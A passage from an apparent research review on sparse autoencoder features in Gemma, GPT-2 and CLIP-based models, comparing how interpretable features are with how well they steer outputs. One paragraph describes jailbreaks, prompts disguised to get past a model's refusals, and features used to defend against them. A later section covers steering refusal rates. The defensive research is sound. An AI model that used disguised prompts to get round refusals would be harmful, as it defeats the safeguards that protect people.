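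The "primary" feature did have an effect that is easy to describe. Its output score was close to zero because none of its 20 listed tokens became likely as the next word, and "school" was probably not among them. A low output score can therefore mean either that the feature has little effect or that the logit lens describes its effect poorly.

### Input scores early, output scores late

Arad and colleagues calculated both scores for 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, input scores were high and output scores were near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in the layers between scored low on both. Arad and colleagues concluded that early features mostly detect patterns in the input and late features mostly influence the output.

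That fits what other researchers have found about neurons, but the scores probably exaggerate the contrast. The Gemma models use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into logits at the end, so an early feature for the token "primary" may have a decoder direction close to that token's own vector. The logit lens would then return "primary" whatever the later layers did with it. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the logit lens often restated the tokens that activated the feature in early layers, and came close to the effect of steering only in deeper layers. Part of the rise in output scores may therefore reflect the logit lens becoming more accurate with depth.

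### How much filtering improves steering

To test whether a high output score identifies good features for steering, Arad and colleagues generated 50 short texts with each feature, each from a different opening, and counted how many tokens from the feature's list appeared. The average count per text, which they call generation success, was 0.5 to 0.6 across all features. Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.9 raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4, while removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference.

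Part of this gain comes from dropping the early layers. In the later layers alone, generation success was already about 0.8 before filtering, and the filter raised it to the same 1.1 to 1.4. The test is also similar to the score used for filtering. The score measures the probability of a listed token immediately after a prompt, and the test counts listed tokens over the next 20 positions. Their agreement shows that the effect extends to other prompts and lasts beyond the first word, but not that the text matches the feature's label.

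AxBench is a better test of that, because its judge looks for the concept in the label. On Gemma-2-9B, the steering scores were:

| Features | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| As reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

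The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues describe holds only in comparison with the first row. Their unfiltered features, in the second row, already scored much higher than those in the original benchmark. Compared with the second row, the strictest filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31. At layer 31, about three quarters of the total increase did not come from filtering.

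Arad and colleagues suggest that the higher baseline came from a different sample of instructions or from instability in the judge. They also used a different judge from AxBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and combined its ratings differently. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the three ratings for each response and then averages over responses. Arad and colleagues averaged each rating over responses first and then took the harmonic mean. If one response gets 2 for concept, 0 for instruction and 2 for fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2, AxBench scores both responses zero, for an average of zero. Averaging first gives ratings of 1, 1 and 2, and a score of 1.2, although neither response both included the concept and followed the instruction.

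Averaging first never lowers the score, and it raises the score whenever a feature's successes are spread over different responses. The filtered scores are therefore not comparable with published results for other methods, such as 0.602 and 0.580 for LoRA finetuning. Comparing filtered with unfiltered features is fairer because both are scored by the same rule.

### The concepts that filtering removes

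A filter raises the average by dropping features, so it can't make any new concept steerable. Across all layers, requiring an output score of at least 0.01 excluded about 60% of the features in Arad and colleagues' sample. Their AxBench results don't include how many concepts were left at each threshold. If 200 of the 500 concepts at layer 20 passed the strictest filter, they would average 0.546. Counting the other 300 as zero would bring the average over all 500 down to 0.218, below the 0.293 achieved without a filter.

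Discarding the features that fail the filter does no harm if the goal is to find a few that demonstrate steering, but it can remove the only feature for a concept that someone needs to steer towards. The filtered scores also cover fewer concepts than the published scores for prompting and LoRA, which include all 500. If the concepts that pass are easier for every method, the comparison makes SAEs look better than they are.

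The concepts that pass are probably unusual, because a feature only gets a high output score if it makes one of 20 listed tokens likely as the next word. This favors concepts such as hair or crime, which have characteristic words. A feature for sarcasm or formal writing could change a whole paragraph without making any particular word likely after "In my experience,".

### Why few features score high on both

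When Arad and colleagues plotted the two scores against each other, most features lay close to one axis or the other, so few scored high on both. Much of this apparent trade-off between detecting and steering follows from how they defined the scores.

A feature with a high input score is most active on the tokens in its list. To get a high output score as well, it has to promote at least one token from the same list. The simplest way would be to promote the token it is active on, but words rarely follow themselves in ordinary text. A feature that activated on "contact" and promoted "contact" would usually make the model's predictions worse.

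The exceptions fit this explanation, since they have high input and output scores because their lists happen to include both the words that activate them and the words that tend to come next. One feature at layer 18 has an input score of 0.87 and an output score of 0.22. Its list is mostly forms of "contact", but further down it includes "lenses", and steering with the feature makes the model write about lenses. Similarly, a feature for "mission" at layer 20 makes the model write "statement", and one for "long" at layer 17 makes it write "term".

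Even unrelated scores would produce a similar plot if high values were uncommon. If a fifth of features scored high on each measure independently, only 4% would score high on both. Combining layers lowers that share further, because input scores are high in the layers where output scores are low. If there were a real trade-off, fewer features within a single layer would score high on both than expected by chance.

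The input score is also a poor substitute for interpretability. The apostrophe feature that Cunningham and colleagues described is very easy to name, but it promotes "s". If its list contained "s" and no apostrophes, its input score would be zero. A high input score suggests that a feature has a simple explanation, since the feature responds to a few particular words, but a low score is little evidence either way, because the feature may respond just as clearly to one thing and promote another.

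Such features seem to be common. Liu, Li and colleagues built an AI agent called DAFI (Dual-End Agentic Feature Interpretation), which writes separate descriptions of what activates a feature and what the feature promotes, then tests and revises both. For 215 of 250 features in Gemma-2-2B, both descriptions passed its tests. The two descriptions had the same meaning for only 29% of these 215 features. For another 64%, they differed but were clearly related. One such feature responds to tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai, and another responds to trucks and promotes words about loading and freight. For the remaining 7%, the descriptions had no evident connection. One of these features responds to "progress" and promotes British forms like "whilst".

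These shares are rough, since two researchers who labelled a sample of 40 agreed on the category only 70% of the time. They are still hard to reconcile with a division into features that people can read and features that people can steer with, because most features in the sample had good descriptions of both what activates them and what they change. For example, someone who knew only what activated the tourism feature would expect it to produce text about tourism, and it produced a list of beaches.

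### Choosing by gradients

Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, chose features by their influence on a particular answer, without using the logit lens. They multiply each feature's activation by the gradient of the answer's score with respect to that activation:

$$g_i = \frac{\partial\, p(\text{answer})}{\partial z_i}\, z_i$$

This estimates how much the answer's score would fall if the feature were set to zero, averaged over the tokens in the prompt. It is the same first-order estimate as intervention attribution, applied to ablation. For comparison, they also ranked features by average activation alone.

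They used questions about short passages that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly. After they ablated the ten features with the highest activations, the model still gave exactly the right answer 92% of the time. Ablating the ten with the highest gradient scores cut this to 51%. Activation is therefore a poor guide to which features an answer depends on, although the gradient method had an advantage because it used the correct answer to score features.

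Shu and colleagues also tried to steer the model by removing the top features for one question and inserting those from another question about the same passage, to see whether it would answer the second question instead. With ten features, it gave exactly the second answer in 8.0% of cases for features chosen using gradients, compared with 4.6% for features chosen by activation. With 30 features, the figures fell to 3.6% and 1.0%. Finding the features that support an answer was much easier than using them to produce a different one. The study did not measure whether the chosen features were interpretable.

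### Choosing by a feature's neighbours

Wide dictionaries often split a concept into several features with similar decoder directions. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) measured the smallest steering coefficient that raised a model's refusal rate by at least ten percentage points. Features crowded by close neighbours tended to need smaller coefficients. The rank correlation between crowding and the coefficient was −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, but only −0.29 at the same layer of Gemma-2-2B and about −0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B. The correlation disappeared in the deepest layer tested in Gemma-2-2B.

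Their explanation is geometric. If two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of $c$, adding $\alpha$ times one of them also pushes the activations by about $\alpha c$ along the other. A feature with many close neighbours can work at a smaller coefficient, because steering with it also pushes along directions that may be related to the same behaviour. So a small coefficient doesn't show precise control, since steering may change several features at once. Khan and colleagues tested only refusal and left side effects for later work.

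Liu, Wang and Zou, who found that partly random feature sets sometimes beat the top-ranked ones, suspected that the usual rankings miss useful parts of concepts that are split across several features. These rankings compare how features respond to contrasting texts, such as toxic and harmless ones. Their method therefore keeps some of the top-ranked features and fills the remaining places with neighbours, which are features with similar directions, giving less weight to less similar ones. It raised the success rate in all 24 combinations of two models, three tasks and four rankings, but the median gain was only 1.2 percentage points.

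In one example, two of the five top-ranked features for making text less toxic have labels about anger and vulgar language. The other three are labelled as references to creativity, discussions of values in relationships, and medical test results. Someone choosing features by label would probably have passed over these three. The experiment steered with a large set of features at once, so it can't show whether the three contributed anything or whether their labels were wrong.

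### When choosing by detection works

Jørgensen and Hansen, whose SAEs came close to LoRA on AxBench, chose features mainly by what they detect. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions by topic, and tested how well each feature's activity predicted each tag. They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, removed features with output scores below 0.001, and kept the 50 best matches in each forum.

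In one successful example, they steered the model with a feature they had matched to the tag "alcohol". When asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking. The judge scored this response 1.5.

They then removed the output score from the procedure, leaving only detection, and steering got only slightly worse. Better labels can't fully explain this result, because the chosen features also steered better than random ones when both used Neuronpedia's labels, even without the output score. This is the strongest evidence against the claim by Arad and colleagues that activations poorly predict which features steer well.

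It also seems to contradict AxBench, where choosing by detection didn't help. The results probably differ because the concepts were chosen differently. AxBench starts with 500 fixed concepts and requires a feature for each, however badly the dictionary represents it. Jørgensen and Hansen searched all pairs of features and tags and kept the best matches, so the dictionary largely determined which concepts they tested. Their approach finds features with good names and reliable effects, but it doesn't help with a concept that has no good match.

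The need for labelled posts is another drawback, since SAEs were supposed to work without labelled data. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned some settings on steering results, although the method worked at a layer they had left out of the tuning. Prompting still scored higher than their method, and they couldn't get good steering from Llama-3.1-8B.

### A test in which the output score did not help

Liu, Li and colleagues used DAFI to choose features as well as describe them. For 500 AxBench concepts at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, a language model read DAFI's descriptions and scores and judged whether each feature was likely to steer towards its concept. The researchers compared the resulting ranking with one based on the output score. For each ranking, they averaged the steering scores of the top-ranked features, from a small share up to all 500, and calculated the area under the resulting curve.

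DAFI's area was 30.5% larger than the output score's, but only 23.2% larger than the area with no filter, where the average steering score was 0.140. These figures imply averages of about 0.172 for DAFI and 0.132 for the output score, so choosing features by output score was about 6% worse than using no filter. Without a reported margin of error, the safest reading is that choosing by output score didn't help.

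The test differed in several ways from the one in which the output score had done well:

| | Arad and colleagues | Liu, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-2B |
| Judge | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | gpt-4o-mini |
| Steering strength chosen by | Listed tokens relative to fluency | Judge's overall score |
| Largest strength tried | 100 | 10 |
| Ratings combined | After averaging over responses | For each response |
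| Gain measured | At fixed thresholds | Averaged over all shares kept |
| Effect of filtering | +86% and +21% | −6% |

Liu, Li and colleagues list the first four differences, along with the sample of instructions, and say their result doesn't disprove the earlier one. They suspect model size matters. On Gemma-2-2B, average scores fell once the strength exceeded 2, and from 3 upwards the model mostly repeated tokens. The output score uses a strength of 10. The two groups define strength differently, so these numbers aren't directly comparable, but a score measured at such a high strength could easily favour features that make a small model repeat one word.

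The difference could also come partly from how the ratings are combined, which they don't mention. A feature with a strong effect may make the model express the concept in some responses but let it follow the instruction only in others. Such a feature scores higher if each rating is averaged across responses before the ratings are combined than if each response is scored separately. Features with high output scores may be especially likely to behave this way.

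Jørgensen and Hansen's results help narrow down the explanation. They also used Gemma-2-9B but scored each response separately, and the output score gave them a modest gain. The output score therefore seems somewhat useful on the larger model, with the 86% at layer 20 as the exception. DAFI's advantage is also modest, and it uses about 760,000 language-model tokens per feature. The output score takes about six seconds on one graphics processor.

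### Whether choosing for effect costs interpretability

None of these studies compared the automated interpretability scores of the features a selector kept with those of the features it rejected. Arad and colleagues came close with the input score, but it measures whether a feature detects and promotes the same words. Shu and colleagues and Khan and colleagues did not measure interpretability. DAFI's descriptions cover both what a feature detects and what it changes, but Liu, Li and colleagues did not report whether the features that steered best were easier or harder to describe.

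Wang and colleagues came closest to a direct measurement by plotting individual features' interpretability and steering scores. But when they chose features by the change in token confidence, they didn't report how interpretable those features were.

The indirect evidence on whether interpretability and steerability conflict is mixed. Wang and colleagues' results for the most interpretable Gemma features suggest some conflict, as does the slight negative correlation that Paulo and colleagues found. AxBench suggests almost no relation, and Jørgensen and Hansen's results suggest a positive one. Choosing features for their effects is therefore more likely to be unrelated to their interpretability than to consistently lower it.

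The missing comparison would be easy to run, because SAEBench can score both the features a filter keeps and those it removes. The comparison would have to be made within a single layer. Otherwise, a filter that favours late layers could appear to change interpretability when it had only changed which layers the features came from.

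## Whether a feature has the same effect in every context

Most of the steering measures described so far average a feature's effect over many prompts, which can hide differences between prompts. Anyone steering with a feature needs to know whether an effect seen in a few tests will appear again on the next prompt. Several studies from 2026 found that a feature can respond to the same thing everywhere and still change the output differently from one prompt to the next. A study of steering strength also suggests a way in which interpretability and steerability might conflict.

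### The shape of a feature's effects

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, remove one feature in many contexts and compare the results, a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA). For each context in which the feature is active, they run the rest of the model twice, once from the SAE's full reconstruction and once from the same reconstruction without the feature. They subtract the first run's logits from the second's to get one vector per context, with an entry for every token in the vocabulary. Both runs leave out the reconstruction error, so it can't be mistaken for the effect of the feature.

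Removing feature $i$ subtracts $z_i d_i$, so the edit always has the same direction and only its length depends on the context. Later layers then combine the edit with everything else in the prompt, so the direction of the resulting change in the logits may vary with the context. Hoang and colleagues study these logit changes across contexts.

To test whether a cloud points in one direction, they scale each of the $n$ effects to length 1, which gives $v_1, \dots, v_n$, and average the cosine similarity over all pairs:

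$$C_{\text{ray}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} v_i^\top v_k$$

They call this the directed-ray concentration. It is 1 if every removal changes the logits in the same proportions. Here are two invented features, each removed on four prompts, in a model whose vocabulary contains only "yarn" and "stitch":

| Prompt | Feature A: change in "yarn", "stitch" | Feature B: change in "yarn", "stitch" |
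|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2, 0 | −2, 0 |
| 2 | −1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| 3 | −2.4, −0.7 | 2, 0 |
| 4 | −0.96, 0.28 | 1, 0 |

Scaled to length 1, feature A's four effects are (−1, 0) twice, (−0.96, −0.28) and (−0.96, 0.28). Of the six pairs of effects, one has a cosine of 1, four have 0.96 and one has 0.84, so the concentration, which is the mean cosine, is 0.95. For feature B, two pairs have a cosine of 1 and four have −1, so the concentration is (2 − 4)/6 = −0.33. Hoang and colleagues call a cloud a directed ray only if its concentration is at least 0.80, so only feature A would qualify.

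Clouds with different shapes can have similarly low concentrations. The lowest possible value is $-1/(n-1)$, which is −0.33 for four contexts and −0.016 for 64, the most that Hoang and colleagues kept for any feature. With 64 contexts, effects split evenly between two opposite directions would therefore have nearly the same concentration as effects scattered at random. To distinguish such cases, Hoang and colleagues test for further shapes in a fixed order: a single axis used in both directions, a few distinct directions, and a space of two to eight dimensions that accounts for at least 90% of the variation. Last, they check whether the effects share an average direction and vary around it in only a few dimensions.

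### Stable facts and operations on the prompt

Hoang and colleagues expected the shape to depend on a feature's role, and they borrow two terms from programming to describe it. A value-like feature carries stable information, such as which country a city is in. A pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever the prompt happens to contain, such as copying. They used five tasks to find examples of each:

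| Task | What the model has to do | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Literal Sequence Copying | Find an earlier run of random words and repeat the word that followed it | Pointer-like |
| Word Content | Work out from examples which label goes with which trigger words | Pointer-like |
| PrOntoQA | Apply a rule about invented words, such as "Every storpist is a stopin" | Pointer-like |
| Token Translation | Translate a word, following the pattern of earlier examples | Mixed |
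| RAVEL | Name the country a city is in | Value-like |

The experiments cover three SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 features: a ReLU SAE, a TopK SAE, and a Matryoshka BatchTopK SAE, which is a version of BatchTopK that learns features at several levels of detail. For the first four tasks, Hoang and colleagues picked features that were active at the final token on at least 90% of examples and across nearly all groups of prompts. This gave 239 selections, with some features picked for more than one task. For RAVEL, they used the trained mask from SAEBench, which selects features for swapping one city's country for another's. The mask gave many more selections, of which 10,632 had a measurable effect in enough contexts to classify.

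| Shape of the effects | Pointer-like and mixed | Value-like |
|---|---|---|
| One direction (directed ray) | 3 (1.3%) | 25 (0.2%) |
| One axis used both ways, or several distinct directions | 0 | 26 (0.2%) |
| A few dimensions | 3 (1.3%) | 2,032 (19.1%) |
| Diffuse or unresolved | 74 (31.0%) | 2,589 (24.4%) |
| No shape supported | 159 (66.5%) | 5,960 (56.1%) |

Value-like features were much more likely to have effects confined to a few dimensions. The share was 14% for the ReLU SAE, 30% for Matryoshka BatchTopK and 36% for TopK. But the effects of value-like features were no more likely to have a single direction. Hoang and colleagues explain that removing a feature for France might make other countries more likely in one sentence and other languages more likely in another.

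More than half of the features in both groups fit none of the categories. Hoang and colleagues describe pointer-like effects as overwhelmingly diffuse, but this applies only to the 80 selections that received a label. The other 159 showed neither a clear shape nor clear evidence of being diffuse.

### Important features with no fixed direction

Pointer-like features could have inconsistent effects simply because they don't matter. To test this, Hoang and colleagues ablated all the features selected for a task at once, this time adding the reconstruction error back, on examples the model normally gets right. Removing nine TopK features cut accuracy on Word Content from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine random features that were active about as often and as strongly left accuracy at 93.6% on average over 20 attempts.

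Removing the features lowered accuracy more than the random controls did in all 12 combinations of SAE and task. The smallest fall was 4.3 percentage points, for five ReLU features on copying, and the largest was 82.1, for 20 Matryoshka features on PrOntoQA. Each set was removed as a whole, so the results don't show that every feature in it was necessary.

A feature can matter this much and still have no fixed direction. Suppose a feature is active whenever the model should repeat a word from earlier in the prompt. It would be easy to name. Ablating it lowers the logit of "apple" when the word to repeat is "apple", and the logit of "car" when the word is "car". These changes affect different entries of the logit vector, so their cosine similarity is 0. If every prompt has a different answer, the directed-ray concentration is also 0. Adding the feature's decoder direction can't steer the model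 towards any particular word, because the prompt determines the word.

The copying feature is consistent in another sense, because removing it makes the right answer less likely every time. The ablation check measures this consistency, but the directed-ray concentration does not. Someone who wanted to increase or reduce the model's copying might find the feature quite steerable. The lack of a fixed direction is mainly a problem for steering towards a fixed topic or word, which is what AxBench tests.

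The 0.80 threshold is also hard to meet because the cosine similarity is computed over all of the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary. Suppose removing a feature lowers "yarn" by exactly 3 on every prompt, but also shifts each of the other tokens by about 0.01 in a pattern that differs from prompt to prompt. The squared length of the change in "yarn" is 9, and that of the other shifts combined is 25.6. The cosine similarity between two such effects is about 9/34.6, or 0.26, so the feature would fall far short of a directed ray even though its effect on "yarn" never varied. Irrelevant tokens similarly lowered the correlation between the logit scores of Bricken and colleagues' two Arabic features. Directed rays may therefore be rarer than features with a stable effect on the relevant tokens.

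The study's relevance to steering is also limited because Hoang and colleagues removed each feature at a single token where it was already active, and at its natural strength. Steering usually adds a much larger amount at every token, including where the feature would normally be inactive. They report no interpretability scores for these features, so they infer what each one represents from the task used to select it. The results show that consistent activation and causal importance don't guarantee a consistent effect on the logits, but they don't show whether well-named features are more or less consistent than others.

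### Features that stay active but lose their effect

A feature's effect can also weaken when the wording changes, even if its activation hardly weakens. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) tested this in GPT-2 small on a task where the model must identify which of two people receives something. Munigety trained a small SAE of 1,024 features on 2,000 sentences from this task and chose ten features that each activate when one particular name is the right answer.

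Munigety reworded the original sentences, which had the form "When Mary and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to", into ones like "After Mary and Tom arrived at the park, it was Tom who handed a book to". All ten features stayed strongly active, and each still perfectly separated prompts where its name was the answer from prompts that didn't contain the name. But the average drop in the model's preference for the right name when they were ablated shrank from 0.89 logits to 0.42. The effect of the "Sid" feature fell from 0.85 to 0.08, while that of the "Mary" feature fell only from 0.92 to 0.74.

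The model still solved the reworded task, and the attention heads that account for most of its performance contributed about as much as before. The model apparently relied less on the information in these ten features. An automated interpretability score could not have detected this, because it depends only on activations.

Munigety also compared each feature's effect with its selectivity, defined as its average activation when the name is the answer divided by its average when the name belongs to the giver. The correlation was −0.56, so the most selective features tended to have less effect. Munigety describes the relationship as non-monotonic, meaning that it doesn't run in one direction throughout:

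| Feature | Selectivity ratio | Drop in preference when ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Dan | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Mary | 8.8 | 0.97 |
| Tom | 10.4 | 1.01 |
| David | 11.3 | 0.56 |
| Carol | 13.9 | 0.60 |
| James | 14.2 | 0.64 |
| Jane | 18.8 | 1.16 |
| Adam | 80.2 | 0.52 |
| Eve | 165.2 | 0.30 |
| Sid | 321.5 | 0.34 |

The negative correlation depends on the last three features. Among the other seven, the correlation is about +0.5. With ten features, a correlation of −0.56 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.88 to 0.10, which includes zero. The measured effects also vary between Munigety's experiments. Ablating the "Sid" feature lowered the preference by 0.34 in this test but by 0.85 in the baseline for the rewording test. An effect of 0.85 would have put the feature near the middle of the table.

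Selectivity is a poor measure of interpretability here. A ratio of 321 is so large mostly because the feature barely activated when "Sid" was the giver, which makes the denominator close to zero. All ten features have obvious names, yet their effects differ by a factor of almost four.

### How much of the context a feature reads

Two features with the same name may also use very different amounts of context. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, measure this with gradients. When a feature is active at some token, they calculate how sensitive its activation is to a small change in the input at that token and at each earlier one. Dividing the squared sensitivities by their total gives each position's share of the influence, $p_t$. The feature's nonlocality is the entropy of these shares, averaged over the passages where it is most active:

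$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

$H$ is 0 bits if one token has all the influence and 3 bits if eight tokens have equal influence. In Gemma-2-2B, a feature for the name "Robert" scores near the bottom of the scale, while a feature for expressions of uncertainty scores 5.0 bits, the same as an even spread over 32 tokens.

Lin and colleagues tested whether nonlocality separates token-level features from abstract ones, using 100 features that were more active on a model's reasoning than on other text. They inserted the words most associated with each feature into unrelated passages. Some features became active, which suggests that they respond to the words themselves, while others stayed inactive, which suggests that they depend on context. When one feature of each kind was paired, the context-dependent feature had the higher nonlocality in 73 to 84% of pairs, depending on the layer and SAE,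 compared with 50% expected by chance.

Features with similar decoder directions tended to have similar nonlocality, but features with similar descriptions often did not. Lin and colleagues give the example of two features described as being about beauty. One is active on the word itself and the other on a scene that the text describes as beautiful, a difference that a short label would leave out.

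They used the measure to examine 25 features that an earlier method had selected to protect a model from jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past the model's refusals. That method looks for features whose activation on a harmful request changes when the request is disguised. Yet 21 of the 25 were active almost only on the first token of a prompt, so they did not detect harmful intent and their nonlocality was zero. Steering with these 21 raised the share of attacks the model resisted from 51% to 91%, while steering with the four that responded to content left it at 50%. Steering with a random direction of the same length as the 21-feature edit raised it to 63%, so some of the gain may come from disturbing the model in any direction.

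High nonlocality is not a reliable sign of steerability either. When Lin and colleagues amplified the fifth of a reasoning model's features with the highest nonlocality, its score on a mathematics test rose by 4.6 percentage points, but it also rose by 3.8 points when they amplified the lowest fifth and by 3.6 when they amplified random features. In the other two models they tried, amplifying either the highest or the lowest fifth made performance worse.

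### Crowded features and the force that steering needs

The size of a feature's effect also depends on the steering strength, and a trade-off between interpretability and steerability might arise here. Khan and colleagues tested each feature at eight strengths from 0.25 to 20 on 100 safety-related prompts. They found that features with many close neighbours often needed less strength to raise refusals by ten percentage points. They measured this crowding mainly by the average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder direction and those of its 50 nearest neighbours.

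The link between crowding and the coefficient was strongest in Gemma-2-9B (rank correlation −0.55) and weaker in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-8B, the two were unrelated among features that could produce the effect. Features that couldn't produce it at any strength tended to be more crowded, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

How easily a feature can be steered seems to depend on what its neighbours do as well as how close they are. Khan and colleagues averaged the decoder directions of their selected features to get a general refusal direction. The neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with this direction as the neighbours of hard-to-steer features. This fits the idea that steering works partly through neighbours that promote the same behaviour. Neighbours that represent an unrelated topic, such as knitting, would presumably contribute little to refusal.

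This result may not extend beyond the experiment. Khan and colleagues tested only one behaviour, refusal, and only features that were more active on safety-related prompts and had passed a form of output-score filtering. They detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot", which caught only 57.5% of the refusals that an independent judge identified. They argue that the true correlation is therefore probably stronger. That would follow if the missed refusals were unrelated to crowding, but steering through neighbours could also change how a model words its refusals.

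Crowding also predicted the coefficient itself poorly. A regression on crowding and two related measures explained at most 7% of the variance in held-out data, and in some cases predicted worse than guessing the average. This is partly because the set of coefficients tested was coarse. At one layer of Gemma-2-2B, 87 of the 88 features that worked needed a coefficient of 2, 3 or 5. Crowding can still help researchers decide which features to try first.

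### Whether isolated features are easier to name

If isolated features are easier to name as well as harder to steer with, then the geometry of the dictionary would cause a strict trade-off between interpretability and steerability, because crowding would make features easier to steer with but harder to name. This remains a hypothesis, since Khan and colleagues did not measure how easy their features were to name.

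There is some reason to expect a feature's effect to vary with context. *OrtSAE* (2025) attributes high similarity between decoder directions to features capturing overlapping concepts, and *MetaSAEs* (2026) reports that features blending several concepts tend to get low automated interpretability scores.

Zhang and Wang (2026) provide the closest large-scale evidence in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. They tested more than 28,000 features from over 600 SAEs and ranked them by dominance, a feature's average share of the total activation on a token. To test how well a description fits a feature, they had a language model read the description and rank three passages by how strongly they activate the feature. Guessing would get the order right one time in six. The model got it right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% of the time for the rest. Dominant features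 also appeared in pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.7 about 1.6 times as often as expected.

Dominant features are therefore both harder to describe and more crowded, as the hypothesis requires. But the difference in interpretability is small, and Zhang and Wang grouped features by dominance, not by crowding, so something other than crowding might make dominant features harder to describe.

The evidence for the two halves of the hypothesis is also strongest in different kinds of SAE. Khan and colleagues' strong correlations come from JumpReLU SAEs, where Zhang and Wang found no significant interpretability gap between dominant features and the rest. The gap was largest in BatchTopK SAEs, where crowding predicted steering weakly on Llama and failed to predict it on Qwen. Zhang and Wang suspect that their JumpReLU result reflects a high L0, so the mismatch may not be due to the type of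 SAE itself.

Some crowded features are easy to name. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, Zhang and Wang found one feature that responds to "the" and another that responds to possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, but the features were rarely active on the same token. Zhang and Wang added each direction on 18 prompts where neither feature was active. The two directions raised the logit of a test word, "aim", by 0.56 and 0.61, and their overall effects had a cosine similarity of 0.94. Crowding made the features' names a poor guide to the effects of steering, because the two features had different names but nearly the same effect.

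*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that, in SAEs trained on text embeddings, features further from their neighbours had more similar encoder and decoder directions. If this also holds for SAEs trained on a language model's activations, what activates an isolated feature may better predict what steering with it changes, even if the steering must be stronger. Researchers could test this with SAEs trained to keep their decoder directions apart, as in *OrtSAE* and *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026).

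Even if the hypothesis is right, the trade-off is likely to be weak. If crowding has a correlation of −0.2 with interpretability and 0.55 with ease of steering, close to the best result for Gemma-2-9B, and nothing else connects the two properties, the correlation between them would be −0.2 × 0.55 = −0.11. Other influences could easily outweigh this. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports a slightly positive rank correlation between interpretability and steering success, 0.06 in SAEs trained without a penalty on large weights and 0.14 in those trained with one.

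The trade-off would also concern how strongly one must steer a feature to get an effect, which is only one meaning of steerability. The AxBench steering score would mostly not reflect this trade-off, because it uses the best coefficient for each feature.

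## Pruning or training a dictionary for one property or for both

To test whether improving one property damages the other, researchers have to prune or train a dictionary to favour one, then measure both. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) did this for an image model in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*. They describe a trade-off between interpretability and steerability, but the two scores are almost unrelated in their counts. Other researchers changed how they train SAEs. Three of the studies below measured both properties, and two of those found gains in both.

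### Naming image features

Kulkarni and colleagues studied CLIP, a model with one encoder for images and another for text. CLIP gives an image and a matching caption similar vectors, so it can score how well any word matches any image. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on one layer of CLIP's image encoder, using ImageNet photographs.

They named the features with a method for labelling neurons that Oikarinen and Weng introduced in *CLIP-Dissect* (2022). It needs a collection of images and a list of candidate words. CLIP scores every word against every image, and the researcher records how strongly the neuron responds to each image. The neuron then gets the word whose scores best match its responses. For a word $t$, the match is

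$$\mathrm{sim}(t) = \sum_x \log\big(1 + q_x\,(p(t \mid x) - 1)\big) - \log p(t)$$

where $p(t \mid x)$ is the probability CLIP gives the word for image $x$. The weight $q_x$ falls from 0.998 for the image that activates the neuron most to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for all others. A word that doesn't fit the top image at all loses 6.2 points, while one that doesn't fit the hundredth loses 3.5. The last term, $p(t)$, measures how well the word fits the layer's neurons in general, so a word that suits every neuron gets little credit.

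Kulkarni and colleagues use the winning word as the feature's label and the strength of the match, from 0 to 1, as its interpretability score. Unlike the automated interpretability score, this score doesn't test whether anyone could use the label to predict when the feature is active.

The match tracks the quality of the label. Oikarinen and Weng compared the labels of 500 neurons with the images that activated them most, and the average rating was 0.655 out of 1. Neurons with a match above 0.16 averaged 0.75, and the rest averaged 0.53. Some of the errors matter for steering. One neuron that probably detected stripes got the label "zebra", and one that probably detected blue got "underwater". The labels also fit the strongest activations best. Many images in the top 1% or 5% of a neuron's activations were only slightly related to its label.

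### Steering with a blank image

Kulkarni and colleagues tested steering with LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images by passing CLIP's output to a language model. They gave it a plain white image, set one SAE feature to a high value of 50 throughout the image, and asked, "What is shown in this image? Use exactly one word!" A separate model then turned the answer and the feature's label into vectors, and the steerability score is the cosine similarity between them. A feature labelled "lake" made LLaVA answer "lake", while one labelled "toiletries" made it answer "strawberry".

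This is an easier test than AxBench, because a blank image contains nothing that competes with the feature and a one-word answer can't lose fluency. The scores also have a narrow useful range, since even unrelated words usually have some similarity. CLIP's own neurons averaged 0.173, compared with 0.232 for the SAE's features.

Both scores depend on the same label, as in Wang and colleagues' study. So if no word on the list describes a feature, that feature will probably score low on both, whatever effect it has on the output.

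### Four groups of features

Kulkarni and colleagues split the features at the average of each score, which gives four groups. They repeated the analysis for a second version of LLaVA, which uses the image encoder DINOv2 instead of CLIP, and for UnCLIP, a model that generates a new image from CLIP's representation of an existing one. The last two rows of the table follow from their counts:

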